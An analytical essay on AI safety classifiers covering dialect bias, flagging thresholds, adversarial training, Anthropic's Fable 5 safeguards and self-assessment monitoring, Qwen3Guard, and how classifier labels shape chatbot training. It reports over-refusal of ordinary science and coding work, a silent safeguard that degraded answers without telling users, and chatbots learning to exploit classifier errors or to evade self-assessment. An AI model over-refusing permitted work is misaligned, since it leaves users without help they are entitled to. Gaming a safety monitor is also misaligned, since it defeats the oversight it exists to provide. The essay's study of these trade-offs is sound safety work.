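In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that markers of African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets (cited in Xu and colleagues). A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse and flag a friendly message written in it. More data of the same kind won't help, because the labels will have the same bias. Sap and colleagues proposed priming annotators, which means asking them to consider the writer's likely dialect or race before they judge a message.

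The datasets behind this finding are now at least seven years old. Many current guard models learn from examples that language models wrote or labelled, so their false-alarm rates on the dialect could be higher or lower. A language model may reproduce the old bias in its labels. It may also write too few harmless examples in the dialect for the classifier to learn to treat the dialect as ordinary.

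Researchers could test a current guard model by writing the same harmless messages in two dialects and comparing the false-alarm rates at the same threshold. An overall rate can hide a large difference between dialects. Suppose 5% of harmless messages are in one dialect, and a classifier flags 10% of those but only 1% of the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate is 1.45%, which looks acceptable, although it flags harmless messages in that dialect ten times as often as the others.

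Names of groups cause a similar problem when they appear mostly in hateful examples, as "all immigrants" did in OpenAI's early training data. Xu and colleagues list several remedies from 2018. One team balanced its dataset, and another added copies of the training examples with the genders swapped. If "he" and "she" appear equally often in messages with the same label, neither word helps a classifier predict the label.

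Adversarial data can make the imbalance worse. In Dinan and colleagues' 2019 experiment, 25% of a sample of adversarial messages targeted a protected group, compared with 16% of ordinary offensive messages. The harmless examples came from small talk about hobbies and pets, which probably mentioned such groups much less often. A classifier trained on this mixture could therefore learn to treat the mention of a group as evidence that a message is offensive.

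### Topics that harmless and harmful users share

Some requests are ambiguous even to an expert. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Someone planning a poisoning could ask for the same procedure in the same words.

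A classifier that reads only the text has to treat identical messages alike, so if a scientist and a poisoner send the same message, it must either flag both or pass both. Telling them apart takes information about the user, which more training examples can't provide. Anthropic has set up access programmes in which vetted biologists and security professionals use its models with more permissive safeguards. This moves part of the decision from the classifier to the people who vet applicants, and students or independent researchers who don't qualify still get false alarms.

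An operator can also choose to avoid whole topics. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual content, and had the chatbot change the subject when the classifier detected one of them. In ordinary conversations, the chatbot changed the subject in 8.0% of replies. When people compared conversations with and without the topic classifier, 63% preferred the chatbot without it. The changes of subject may not fully explain that preference, because a system that combined the topic classifier with a safety classifier changed the subject just as often, and people were evenly split between that system and the unguarded chatbot.

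### Thresholds set low because a miss is costly

An operator may flag a message that it knows is probably harmless. Let p be the probability that a message is unsafe, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Passing the message has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a harmful message is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold for flagging is a 0.5 probability that the message is harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.01, and 99 out of 100 messages at that threshold are harmless. These thresholds assume that the operator knows the true probability, which an uncalibrated score doesn't provide.

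*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which the company deliberately sets to flag some requests that it knows are likely to be benign. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may only reach tasks inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm.

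How much harm a missed message can do also depends on which chatbot would answer it. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, biology and chemistry questions trigger a switch to another model on Fable 5 but not on Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those fields. The same harmless question can therefore be flagged on one model and pass on another.

### Whether training on adversarial examples raises false alarms

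Training on adversarial messages teaches a classifier to detect harm in ordinary-looking text, which could also make it flag more harmless messages. Dinan and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this. The table shows how their classifiers did on Wikipedia comments. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, gives the number of harmless comments flagged for every 1,000 offensive comments in the test set, including those the classifier missed.

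| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.3% | 81.5% | 141 |
| After 3 rounds of ordinary offensive messages | 82.2% | 82.0% | 178 |
| After 1 round of adversarial messages | 78.6% | 84.3% | 230 |
| After 2 rounds | 73.3% | 85.4% | 311 |
| After 3 rounds | 71.4% | 86.1% | 346 |

After three rounds of adversarial training, a classifier caught 45 more offensive comments per 1,000 than the baseline but also flagged 205 more harmless ones. A classifier trained on the same amount of ordinary data flagged only 37 more harmless comments than the baseline, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the increase.

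Small talk shows the same pattern. One test set mixed 100 ordinary offensive messages with 900 harmless ones. The published precision and recall imply that the baseline flagged 16 of the harmless messages, the classifier with ordinary training flagged 11, and the one with adversarial training flagged 34.

The choice of cut-off may account for part of this. Dinan and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each classifier its best F1 on the kind of data it was trained on. Adversarial messages tend to get low scores, so the best cut-off for them is probably lower, and a lower cut-off also flags more harmless messages. Comparing the classifiers at equal recall would separate this effect from differences in what they had learned.

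In a 2020 experiment, Xu and colleagues counted how often each two-stage system changed the subject in ordinary conversations.

| Classifier beside the chatbot | Parameters | Trained on provoked conversations | Replies interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues' classifier | 218 million | No | 4.9% |
| New classifier | 256 million | No | 2.6% |
| New classifier with extra machine-labelled data | 622 million | No | 0.3% |
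| New classifier with adversarial dialogues | 622 million | Yes | 0.3% |

The classifier trained on adversarial dialogues interrupted 0.3% of replies, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary new classifier, which had itself been trained on the adversarial messages from 2019. But the first classifier was more than twice as large, and another of the same size reached 0.3% without the dialogues. So a classifier can train on adversarial dialogues and still rarely interrupt, but this comparison doesn't show that the dialogues reduced interruptions. Some interruptions may have been correct, since people can write unsafe messages in ordinary conversations.

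The harmless examples may explain why the two experiments differ. In 2019, every adversarial message was offensive, and the harmless messages came from small talk. In the 2020 dialogues, about 60% of the messages were safe, and many came from the same tense conversations as the unsafe ones. The later classifier could therefore learn that a conversation about a sensitive subject contains both safe and unsafe messages.

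A more recent case fits this explanation, although it isn't a controlled test. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic said less capable models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The classifier stopped it in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Finding a bug to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it, so blocking the latter without more false alarms would require many harmless training examples close to the boundary.

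### The refusal rates of Constitutional Classifiers

In a post on the second generation of its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic writes that the first generation caused a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless queries. The second refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop.

The 87% improvement comes from treating both figures as rates. Cunningham and colleagues also call the first figure, 0.38%, a rate, but it is an increase, which counts only refusals that wouldn't have happened without the classifiers. A rate counts every message they flag. If the chatbot would have refused some of the flagged messages anyway, the first system flagged more than 0.38% of traffic, and the improvement was larger than 87%. The second figure covers all flagged traffic, so it may include correct flags as well as errors.

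Refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05% correspond to 3,800 and 500 refusals per million exchanges. That is a large improvement for the average user, but the remaining refusals aren't spread evenly across users. If 1% of exchanges were about biology or chemistry and all the flags fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a 5% rate for those exchanges. A chemistry teacher might then see a refusal every day or two, while most people would never see one.

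### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it accepted far more false alarms than these figures suggest. The new classifiers covered three areas:

- **Cybersecurity:** finding and exploiting software flaws, along with other steps in an attack.
- **Biology and chemistry:** most requests on either subject.
- **Distillation:** attempts to extract the model's abilities on a large scale in order to train a competing model.

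When a classifier fired, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons. It said it went further because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability is useful in gene therapy but could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. The company also wanted to release the model quickly, and later explained that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed it by weeks or months.

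Users soon reported false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and was switched to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier overreacted to a word or correctly applied a policy that covered most of biology.

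Anthropic reported that the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts every session with a switch to Opus 4.8, whether or not the request was harmless, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. It also counts a session with twenty switches the same as a session with one. Because it is an average over all sessions, it gives little information about how often the safeguards fired for users in the affected fields.

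Independent testers found much higher rates, which *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects:

| Tester or test | Material | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These tests contain more science and technical work than ordinary chats do, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's figure. But they show that false alarms affected some users much more than others. A biology student would rarely have been able to use the new model for coursework, while someone who used Fable 5 to edit letters might never have seen a switch.

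The strongest criticism concerned a fourth safeguard. Anthropic also restricted help with developing advanced language models, but in this case it did not notify the user. The system kept using Fable 5 but made its answers worse, for example by altering the prompt or the model's activations. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

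In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who builds open models, calls the visible classifiers frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. He objects to the silent safeguard because it misled users and seemed to protect Anthropic's competitive position more than anyone's safety. Anthropic justified it by arguing that speeding up other developers could produce equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Secrecy makes false alarms harder to correct, because a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or a safeguard intervened, and so may never report the mistake.

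The day after the launch, Anthropic replaced the silent safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of US export controls. It restored access on 1 July with the classifier that flags more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards in August. By then Opus 5 answered flagged biology requests. Anthropic expected far fewer switches to Opus 5 on questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them. The 85% reduction in its August announcement covered all biology-related switches. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch post for the next version, gives the same percentage for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the first figure would include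 correct flags that disappeared along with the mistaken ones.

In the same launch post, Anthropic reports around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the reduction came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 may help users find software vulnerabilities, though not exploit them, so requests that used to count as violations are now allowed. This could have reduced interventions even if the classifier got no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of the policy change from that of any improvement in the classifier.

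### How the cost depends on the action

The threshold formula includes F, the penalty for a false alarm, which depends on what the operator does after a flag. If the flag only triggers a second classifier, as in Anthropic's two-stage system, F is close to zero.

Fable 5 allows a comparison between a weaker reply and a refusal, because the same flag could lead to either. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged request. Developers who used the model through the API, the interface for software, got a refusal unless they had turned on the switch to Opus. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports how Vals AI scored the model both ways:

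| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

The difference on GPQA Diamond comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 38% of the questions, all of them ordinary exam material. When Opus answered the refused questions, the overall score barely changed, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the refusals. A student would hardly have noticed them either, but without Opus would have got no answer to more than a third of the test.

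Closing an account harms a user more than refusing a message. The user can no longer use the chatbot for anything, including subjects that no classifier would flag, and rephrasing doesn't help. An operator that closes accounts automatically therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that sends a question to another model. Repeated flags may not be strong enough evidence, because a virologist could trigger the same false alarm every day.

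A report to the police has the most serious consequences for a harmless user. In early 2026, OpenAI faced criticism for not initially telling police about the ChatGPT activity of the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, told the company to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI was also under pressure to review conversations it had already flagged and make sure the right cases reached the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national standard for reporting and said OpenAI would help the province argue for one.

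In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown predicts that stricter reporting will lead to more wrongful flags. He compares stricter reporting with automatic reports of child sexual abuse images, which flagged parents who had photographed their own child in the bath, and with no-fly lists, from which innocent people struggled to remove their names. A system that monitors chats would need a threshold to separate role-play and fantasy from a serious plan. Leyton-Brown doesn't oppose monitoring in principle, but he argues that society should have a say in how it works and how much privacy users can expect, rather than leave those decisions to private companies.

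A missed attacker may kill people, and a false alarm may send police to an innocent person's home. Suppose an operator decides that missing an attacker is 1,000 times as bad as reporting a harmless user. By the formula, it should report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and about 999 out of 1,000 people at that threshold would be harmless. The operator can report fewer harmless people by using the low threshold only to select conversations for trained reviewers, who then apply a much higher one before calling the police. But the reviewers would have to read many private conversations, most of them from people who had done nothing wrong.

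## Classifiers that label data and classifiers that act on live conversations

The same classifier may label stored conversations or act on live ones. An annotation-time classifier produces a stored label, which developers might use to remove an example from a training set, score a chatbot in a safety test or send a conversation to a reviewer. A deployment-time classifier changes a conversation that is still going on, for example by blocking or replacing a reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the system can instead steer the reply without stopping it. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the ones Claude already has from the operator.

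If a deployment-time classifier stopped running for an hour, some users would get different replies, whereas stopping an annotation-time classifier would only leave a gap in the records. Both kinds can use the same architecture. Large operators tend to run both. Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for its more capable models, lists "Real-time Classifier Guards" and "Offline Monitoring" separately.

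| | Annotation time | Deployment time |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Minutes or days | Usually a fraction of a second |
| Text available | The finished conversation | The conversation so far, often with half a reply |
| Cost per message | Can be high, because the developer can label a sample | Has to be low, because every message needs a check |
| Threshold | Depends on what the label is for | Depends on how many interrupted conversations the operator will accept |
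| Who pays for an error | Users of the model that somebody later trains, or readers of a misleading test result | The user who gets no answer, or the victim of a request that got through |
| Correction | Possible until somebody trains on the label | Usually too late for that conversation |
| Attackers | Few, and they rarely learn the verdict | Some users rephrase until a message passes |

The extra time lets developers have each conversation judged more than once. The Ash audit had a language model judge each conversation four times, which would be slow and expensive for every message on a live service. Later messages can also change the verdict, and a live classifier has to act before it receives them. For example, somebody who asks how many sleeping pills are fatal may explain three messages later that they are writing a safety leaflet for a care home, or may say that they have been saving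 pills.

Operators can reverse some live decisions, but they can't give users back the time they spent without an account. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against account bans between January and June 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. This ratio isn't a false-alarm rate for classifiers, because many banned users never appeal and a ban doesn't have to start with a classifier.

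### Why one threshold rarely suits both

In a hypothetical example, a classifier with two possible thresholds screens 100,000 messages, of which 2,000 are unsafe. At the low threshold, it flags 95% of the unsafe messages and 5% of the harmless ones. At the high threshold, it flags 60% of the unsafe messages and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages flagged | 1,900 | 1,200 |
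| Unsafe messages passed | 100 | 800 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 4,900 | 98 |
| Precision | 28% | 92% |
| Unsafe share of the messages that pass | 0.11% | 0.81% |

A live chatbot that refuses every flagged message would refuse 4,900 harmless requests at the low threshold and 98 at the high one. Most general chatbots would need a threshold close to the high one, unless the 700 extra misses could do serious harm.

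A developer cleaning a training set would normally choose the low threshold. It removes 4,900 harmless examples, which the developer can replace by collecting about 5% more data, and it leaves only an eighth as many unsafe examples as the high threshold does. F is close to zero in the formula from the discussion of false alarms, because nobody was waiting for an answer.

This reasoning fails if the false alarms are systematic. Suppose 1,000 of the harmless messages are about preventing suicide and the classifier flags 800 of them. The training set still loses only 5% of its harmless messages, but it loses 80% of the examples that could teach a chatbot to answer a worried parent. Collecting more data doesn't restore the balance, because the classifier will remove 80% of the new examples too. Live users can complain about refusals, but the developer has to look for gaps in the training data,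 for instance by counting the removed messages by topic.

The best threshold for annotation also depends on how the labels will be used. If the developer wants unsafe examples to train another classifier, the low threshold is a poor choice, because 72% of the messages it labels unsafe are harmless. One solution is to use both thresholds. Messages above the high one get the label "unsafe", messages below the low one get the label "harmless", and people read the 5,502 in between. Discarding those would take less work, but they include many of the borderline cases that are most useful for training a new classifier.

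A safety test may need only a correct total. If the tester knows the classifier's recall and false-alarm rate on similar messages, the true share of unsafe messages is

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

At the low threshold, the classifier flags 6.8% of the messages, more than three times the true share. The formula gives (6.8 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 2%, which is the true share. But the formula can't help a live user whose message was wrongly flagged, because it corrects the total without identifying the mistaken flags.

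### The two variants of Qwen3Guard

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two variants of a guard model built by Alibaba's Qwen team, one for complete texts and one for replies in progress. The first, the generative variant, receives a policy and a conversation and writes out whether the latest prompt or reply is safe, controversial or unsafe. It also gives a harm category and, for a reply, states whether the chatbot refused. The streaming variant adds two sets of classification layers to a Qwen3 language model. One set classifies the user's prompt once it is complete, and the other classifies the reply after every token.

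*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, uses the generative variant to label data. The same variant could check live replies, but it would reprocess earlier text at each check. The Qwen team simulated this by resubmitting the whole reply so far after every 32 tokens. A 640-token reply would require 20 checks and 6,720 tokens of reply text, whereas the streaming variant processes each of the 640 tokens once.

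The streaming variant is somewhat less accurate. The table gives average F1 for the largest and smallest models.

| Test texts | 8 billion parameters, generative | 8 billion, streaming | 0.6 billion, generative | 0.6 billion, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| English replies | 83.9% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1% | 84.4% | 80.8% | 80.5% |
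| Chinese replies | 87.1% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 81.9% |
| Multilingual prompts (RTP-LX) | 85.0% | 82.7% | 74.8% | 64.4% |
| Multilingual replies | 77.6% | 75.8% | 74.2% | 70.6% |

The Qwen team puts the average drop at around two points and attributes it to the streaming variant having to work quickly and from partial text. The English and Chinese results fit the partial-text explanation, since the drop is larger for replies than for prompts, which both variants read in full. But reading only part of the text can't explain the biggest drop, 10.4 points for the smallest model on multilingual prompts. An operator with users in many languages would do better with a larger streaming model.

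These averages are also higher than an operator should expect, because the Qwen team used whichever mode scored better on each test set, strict (where "controversial" counts as unsafe) or loose (where it counts as safe). A live service has to choose a mode before it knows which one will suit its traffic. On the English prompt tests, the largest generative model averages about 86% in either mode, while the streaming model averages 86.7% in strict mode and 85.5% in loose mode, so the two variants differ by less than a point in each mode.

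The better mode depends on how strict the test's policy is. On Aegis, which has a strict policy, the largest generative model scored 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive 2022 test set, it scored 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. The gap between modes can also vary with the kind of text. On Arabic replies, the scores were almost equal (77.2% strict and 77.5% loose), but on the Arabic prompts in RTP-LX they were 88.4% in strict mode and 43.5% in loose mode.

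The team used two decision boundaries to create the "controversial" label. It split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples so that one model leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and messages on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". With this label, an operator can choose a boundary later without retraining. For the 4-billion-parameter model, F1 rose with the extra label from 70.2% to 80.2% on OpenAI's test set (in loose mode) and from 86.1% to 90.9% on Aegis (in strict mode).

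The generative variant also helped to label the streaming variant's training data. A label for a complete reply says nothing about where the harm begins, which is the difficulty Anthropic met with harmless opening paragraphs. The Qwen team located the starting point in four steps:

1. **Cut the reply.** Software cuts an unsafe or controversial reply after each token, and several language models write continuations from that point.
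2. **Judge the continuations.** The generative variant labels each completed reply. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the cut is a candidate.
3. **Check the text so far.** A larger model, Qwen3-235B, judges only the words before the cut. This step is necessary because a model may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.
4. **Assign the labels.** The first token that passes both checks marks the start of the harm. That token and all later ones get the reply's label, and the earlier ones count as safe.

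The team chose the 85% cut-off because its results agreed well with human labels. In live use, the streaming variant guards against stray errors by flagging a reply only if it labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial, which delays the flag by one token. If the generative variant consistently misjudges some topic, the streaming variant will probably learn the same mistake, despite the check by the larger model.

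Detection speed matters for live replies but not for stored text, so the team tested the streaming variant's speed separately. In 813 replies, people marked the first sentence that became unsafe or controversial, and the streaming variant's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. It did worse on 569 examples that included a chatbot's written reasoning before the answer, where it detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

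### Anthropic's self-assessment system

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that runs on live traffic but doesn't act on it. After each reply, software gives Claude a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a label with five parts: whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The assessment adds little computation because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory, and only the instruction and a few words of output are new.

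Business Today reports that self-assessment doesn't block requests, and that its labels go to offline review and aren't shown to users. Anthropic's live safeguards still handle blocking. Self-assessment runs seconds after each reply, but it is an annotation-time classifier because stopping it for an hour wouldn't change the replies users get. An investigation might later lead to action against an account, but that would be a separate decision.

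According to Anthropic's post, Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority cases among them. Its false-positive rate was 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model that receives instructions for the task instead of special training. The first two figures measure agreement with this classifier, which also makes mistakes.

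An invented example shows how far agreement can be from accuracy. Suppose that 10,000 conversations are harmful. The stronger classifier also flags 10,000, but only 8,000 of those are harmful, so it has 2,000 false alarms and 2,000 misses. Self-assessment agrees with 7,800 of its flags. The true recall of self-assessment could then be anywhere from 58% to 98%:

- **58%** if it repeats all 2,000 false alarms and finds none of the harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.
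- **98%** if it repeats none of the false alarms and finds all of the missed conversations.

The first case is more likely if both models have the same blind spots. But Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified, so some of its disagreements with other classifiers are probably correct. If the 1% false-positive rate was also measured against the stronger classifier, it includes such discoveries as errors. To measure accuracy, people would have to read a random sample of conversations, including ones that neither system flagged, as the clinicians did in the Ash audit.

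The 94% agreement on high-priority conversations is encouraging for a review queue, where those cases should come first. Agreement may be high partly because these cases are obvious. A plain request for help with a cyberattack is easier for both models to detect than a series of innocent-looking questions.

A 1% false-positive rate would be hard to accept in a classifier that blocks replies, because it would produce 10,000 flags per million harmless conversations. Anthropic's live cascade flagged 500 exchanges per million in its December 2025 test. The units differ, since a conversation can contain many exchanges, but the gap is large. The higher rate is more workable for self-assessment because reviewers can start with the highest-priority flags and stop when they run out of time. However, according to Business Today, Anthropic may retain flagged conversations for investigation, so a harmless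 user may lose some privacy without learning of the flag.

If a user has persuaded Claude that a request is part of a legitimate security test, Claude may repeat that explanation when it labels its own conversation, a risk that a separate classifier avoids. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade it. But attackers never see the label, unlike a live block, so they can't easily find out which attempts worked.

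### Classifiers and labels that change jobs

Developers sometimes give one classifier both jobs, as Xu and colleagues did in a 2020 experiment. The training data and the live safeguard then follow the same policy, but the second check adds much less protection than one would expect from its error rate. If two classifiers each miss 10% of unsafe messages and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. But if one classifier checks both the training data and the live replies at the same threshold, any kind of message it misses in the data will also get past it in the replies.

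Separate thresholds solve part of this problem. A harmful message that scores 0.4 would pass a live threshold of 0.8 but not a data-cleaning threshold of 0.3. A harmful message that scores 0.05 would pass both, and these misses matter most to a developer who wants two layers of protection. The developer needs a different classifier or human readers to find them.

The other difficult case is a live flag that a developer stores and later uses as a training label. The classifier's threshold may have been high to avoid annoying users during live conversations. At the high threshold in the earlier example, 800 of the 2,000 unsafe messages passed. If the developer treats every unflagged message as safe, those 800 enter the new training set with the wrong label, and a classifier trained on them learns to let similar messages through.

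The stored text may be incomplete too. If the live classifier stopped a reply after 60 tokens, nobody knows what the rest would have contained, so a mistaken flag may be impossible to recognise. Blocked replies will also be shorter on average, and a new classifier could learn to treat an unfinished sentence as a sign of danger.

Developers can avoid some of this by storing the classifier's score along with its verdict, so they can apply a different threshold later. They can also have a slower classifier judge the whole conversation again and ask people to check samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. Checking the unflagged sample takes more work because unsafe messages are rare in it, but without it developers will find only false alarms, not the unsafe messages the classifier missed.

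Labels produced for monitoring can also be used to improve live protection. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. If a developer trains a live classifier directly on such labels, an error that would have sent a harmless conversation to a review queue can instead cause a refusal, so the 1% false-positive rate that was acceptable for the queue is too high.

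## How a classifier's labels are used to train a chatbot

If a classifier flags an exchange in a chatbot's training data, the developer can delete the exchange, tag it as unsafe or replace the reply with a safer one. The developer can also have the classifier label the chatbot's own replies during training and convert those labels into rewards. The chatbot can run without the classifier once training ends.

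### One unsafe exchange, four treatments

In an example from Xu and colleagues (2020), someone writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and gets the answer "I accept that I hate you too." A chatbot trained on this exchange becomes slightly more likely to answer a similar message with an insult.

If the developer deletes the exchange, the chatbot doesn't learn the insult, but it also gets no example of a good answer to a hostile message. Xu and colleagues point out that their chatbots often copied words from the user's message. A chatbot never trained on hostile messages might therefore repeat the user's offensive language.

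Baked-in safety keeps the hostile message in the training data and replaces the answer. In the 2020 version, if the classifier flagged either the message or the answer, the answer was replaced with an offer to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding, chosen at random from a list of 1,087 topics. The chatbot learns from these examples to change the subject after a hostile message.

With tagging, the insult stays in the training data, but software adds the tag "unsafe" to the input. Exchanges the classifier passes get the tag "safe". The chatbot learns both kinds of answer and which tag goes with each. When it talks to users, software adds "safe" to every input. The developer loses no data, but the chatbot can still write insults, and anyone who controls the tag can ask for them.

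In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own answers to the hostile message, and the classifier's scores help set the rewards. A simple reward is

r = h − λ × s

The chatbot's reward for an answer is h − λs, where h is a score for helpfulness, s is the classifier's estimate of the chance that the answer is unsafe, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a witty insult has h = 0.9 and s = 0.95, while a polite change of subject has h = 0.3 and s = 0.02. With λ = 0.5, the reward is 0.425 for the insult and 0.29 for the change of subject, so the chatbot learns to insult. With λ = 1, the rewards are −0.05 and 0.28.

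The first three methods use the classifier's labels for text that somebody else wrote. A reward depends on what the chatbot itself writes, so training can correct mistakes that never occur in the stored data. It can also teach the chatbot to exploit the classifier's errors, because an unsafe answer that the classifier labels safe is not penalized.

Classifier errors affect each method differently. If the classifier misses the insult, deletion and replacement leave the insult in the training data, and tagging teaches the chatbot that it is an example of a "safe" answer. If the classifier wrongly flags a question about breast cancer, deletion removes one useful example, but replacement teaches the chatbot to answer such questions by talking about paddleboarding.

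### Deletion and replacement in the 2020 experiments

Xu and colleagues compared deletion with replacement by training chatbots with 400 million parameters from scratch on Reddit conversations. One kind of deletion removed each exchange in which the classifier flagged the message or the reply, which left 70% of the data. The other removed everything by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left 30%. For baked-in safety, they replaced half of the flagged replies and discarded the other half, so that changes of subject wouldn't take up too much of the chatbot's training.

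The researchers then used Dinan and colleagues' classifier to check the chatbots' replies to Reddit messages. To measure conversational quality, they compared each chatbot's replies in small talk with the replies people had written. The F1 in the table measures how much the words in these replies overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, and is different from a classifier's F1.

| Training on Reddit | Replies flagged | Overlap with human replies (F1) |
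|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 15.9% | 0.153 |
| Offensive authors deleted | 11.1% | 0.157 |
| Flagged exchanges deleted | 5.8% | 0.154 |
| Flagged replies replaced | 0.05% | 0.072 |

The unfiltered chatbot wrote much like the people on Reddit it learned from, since the classifier flagged 16.5% of their replies. Deleting authors removed more than twice as much data as deleting exchanges but worked less well. Xu and colleagues conclude that many people who are usually inoffensive sometimes write something toxic, and deleting authors leaves those messages in the data.

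Replacement removed nearly all flagged replies, but the chatbot changed the subject so often, even in friendly small talk, that its replies overlapped half as much with human replies as before. The 0.05% figure is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot could hold a safe conversation.

The researchers next fine-tuned the chatbots on conversations between crowdworkers, which were meant to teach personality, empathy and the use of knowledge.

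| Training on Reddit | Fine-tuning | Replies flagged | Overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive authors deleted | Ordinary | 6.4% | 0.184 |
| Flagged exchanges deleted | Ordinary | 6.8% | 0.185 |
| Flagged replies replaced | Ordinary | 13.2% | 0.187 |
| Flagged replies replaced | With replacement examples | 6.1% | 0.187 |
| Flagged replies replaced | With three times the weight on those examples | 0.2% | 0.186 |

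Ordinary fine-tuning made the baked-in chatbot a better conversationalist but undid most of its safety. The friendly conversations used for fine-tuning contained no sudden changes of subject, so the chatbot probably unlearned that response. It was then less safe than the chatbots trained on filtered data, perhaps because it had been trained on many hostile messages and could copy from similar ones. Mixing enough replacement examples into the fine-tuning data reduced the flagged share to 0.2% with almost no loss of overlap. A developer who bakes in safety early therefore has to keep training for it during fine-tuning.

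All these percentages depend on the classifier that checked the replies. It was trained on much of the same data as Xu and colleagues' own classifiers, so it probably missed some of the same offensive replies.

### What tags added

Xu and colleagues also trained 400-million-parameter chatbots with tags. The classifier flagged 16.1% of replies from a chatbot without a tag, 6.1% from one given a "safe" tag and 74.4% from one given an "unsafe" tag. The "safe" tag worked about as well as deleting flagged exchanges from the training data, without losing any of it. But changing the tag in the input from "safe" to "unsafe" could make the chatbot far more offensive than the untagged one.

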